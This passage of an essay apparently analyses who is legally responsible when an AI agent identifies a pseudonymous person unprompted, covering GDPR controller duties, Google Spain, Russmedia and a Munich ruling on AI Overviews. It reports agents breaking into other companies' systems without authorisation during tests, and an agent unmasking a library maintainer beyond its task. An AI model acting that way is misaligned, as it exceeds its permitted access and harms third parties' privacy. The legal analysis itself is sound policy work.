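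Whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller" and needs a legal basis. For an agent's research, that basis would usually be a legitimate interest, which applies only if the use is necessary and the person's own interests don't outweigh it. Naming the library's maintainer would probably fail the necessity test, because the agent can answer the question from the release history. A controller that collects data from sources other than the person must also normally inform them within a month. It would have to tell the maintainer that an agent had looked them up, unless an exception applied, such as for disproportionate effort.

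The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets stricter rules for data about health, religion, politics or sexuality. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that these rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly. The rules make an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves. If someone writes about their illness under a pseudonym, the exception arguably does not cover linking the illness to them, because they published the story without revealing that it was theirs.

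The 2014 *Google Spain* ruling lets people ask a search engine to remove a page from the results for their name, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it there, for instance because of the person's role in public life. The page itself stays online. This remedy helps against human searchers, who usually type a name, but an agent can search for a town, a date and an occupation instead and may reach the same page.

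### Responsibility for a link nobody requested

It is unclear who is responsible for these duties when an agent identifies a person on its own initiative. In the library case, the user chose the question and the provider built an agent that decides how to answer it, but neither decided to unmask the maintainer. The user could say they never wanted the name, and the provider could say it was only carrying out the user's task.

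In *Google Spain*, the court treated Google as a controller of the personal data in its search results, even though other people had written the pages and Google had no particular interest in the man who complained. In December 2025, the court also held Russmedia, which ran an online marketplace, responsible as a controller for personal data in an advertisement that an unidentified user had posted. Neither case involved an agent, but both make it harder for a company to escape responsibility by showing that it never meant to expose a particular person.

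A German court has gone further on false statements by treating an AI overview as Google's own content, not as a list of other people's pages. Techdirt describes a temporary injunction from the Regional Court of Munich against Google, whose AI Overviews had wrongly connected two publishers with scams. The system had confused them with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the sources it linked to. An agent that links a forum account to the wrong person makes much the same mistake. But the order was temporary, came from a regional court and concerned false claims about businesses. It does not directly help a person whom an agent identifies correctly.

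Criminal law fits these cases even less well, because it often depends on what a person intended. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* discusses agents that broke into other companies' systems during tests at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had not authorised the break-ins and apparently had not expected them. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a person commits an offence by intentionally gaining access that they know is unauthorised, and it is hard to say who had that intention. This offence wouldn't usually apply to linking accounts, because an agent that reads only public pages normally doesn't break into anything. Any law against deliberately unmasking people would be just as hard to apply when neither the user nor the provider meant to unmask anyone.

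The best rule would make the provider mainly responsible for links that nobody requested, because it chooses the agent's training, tools and memory and can test for such links before release. Users should become responsible when they ask for a name or pass one on. A business that builds its own product on another company's model would fall between the provider and the user, since it may control the tools and the memory but not the training.

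Even a clear rule could be enforced only if someone discovered the link, and the maintainer may never find out about it. Regulators could require providers to keep a full record of each agent run so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent did. But those records would also preserve the link between the maintainer's name and the pseudonym, so providers would have to restrict who can read them and delete them after a fixed period.
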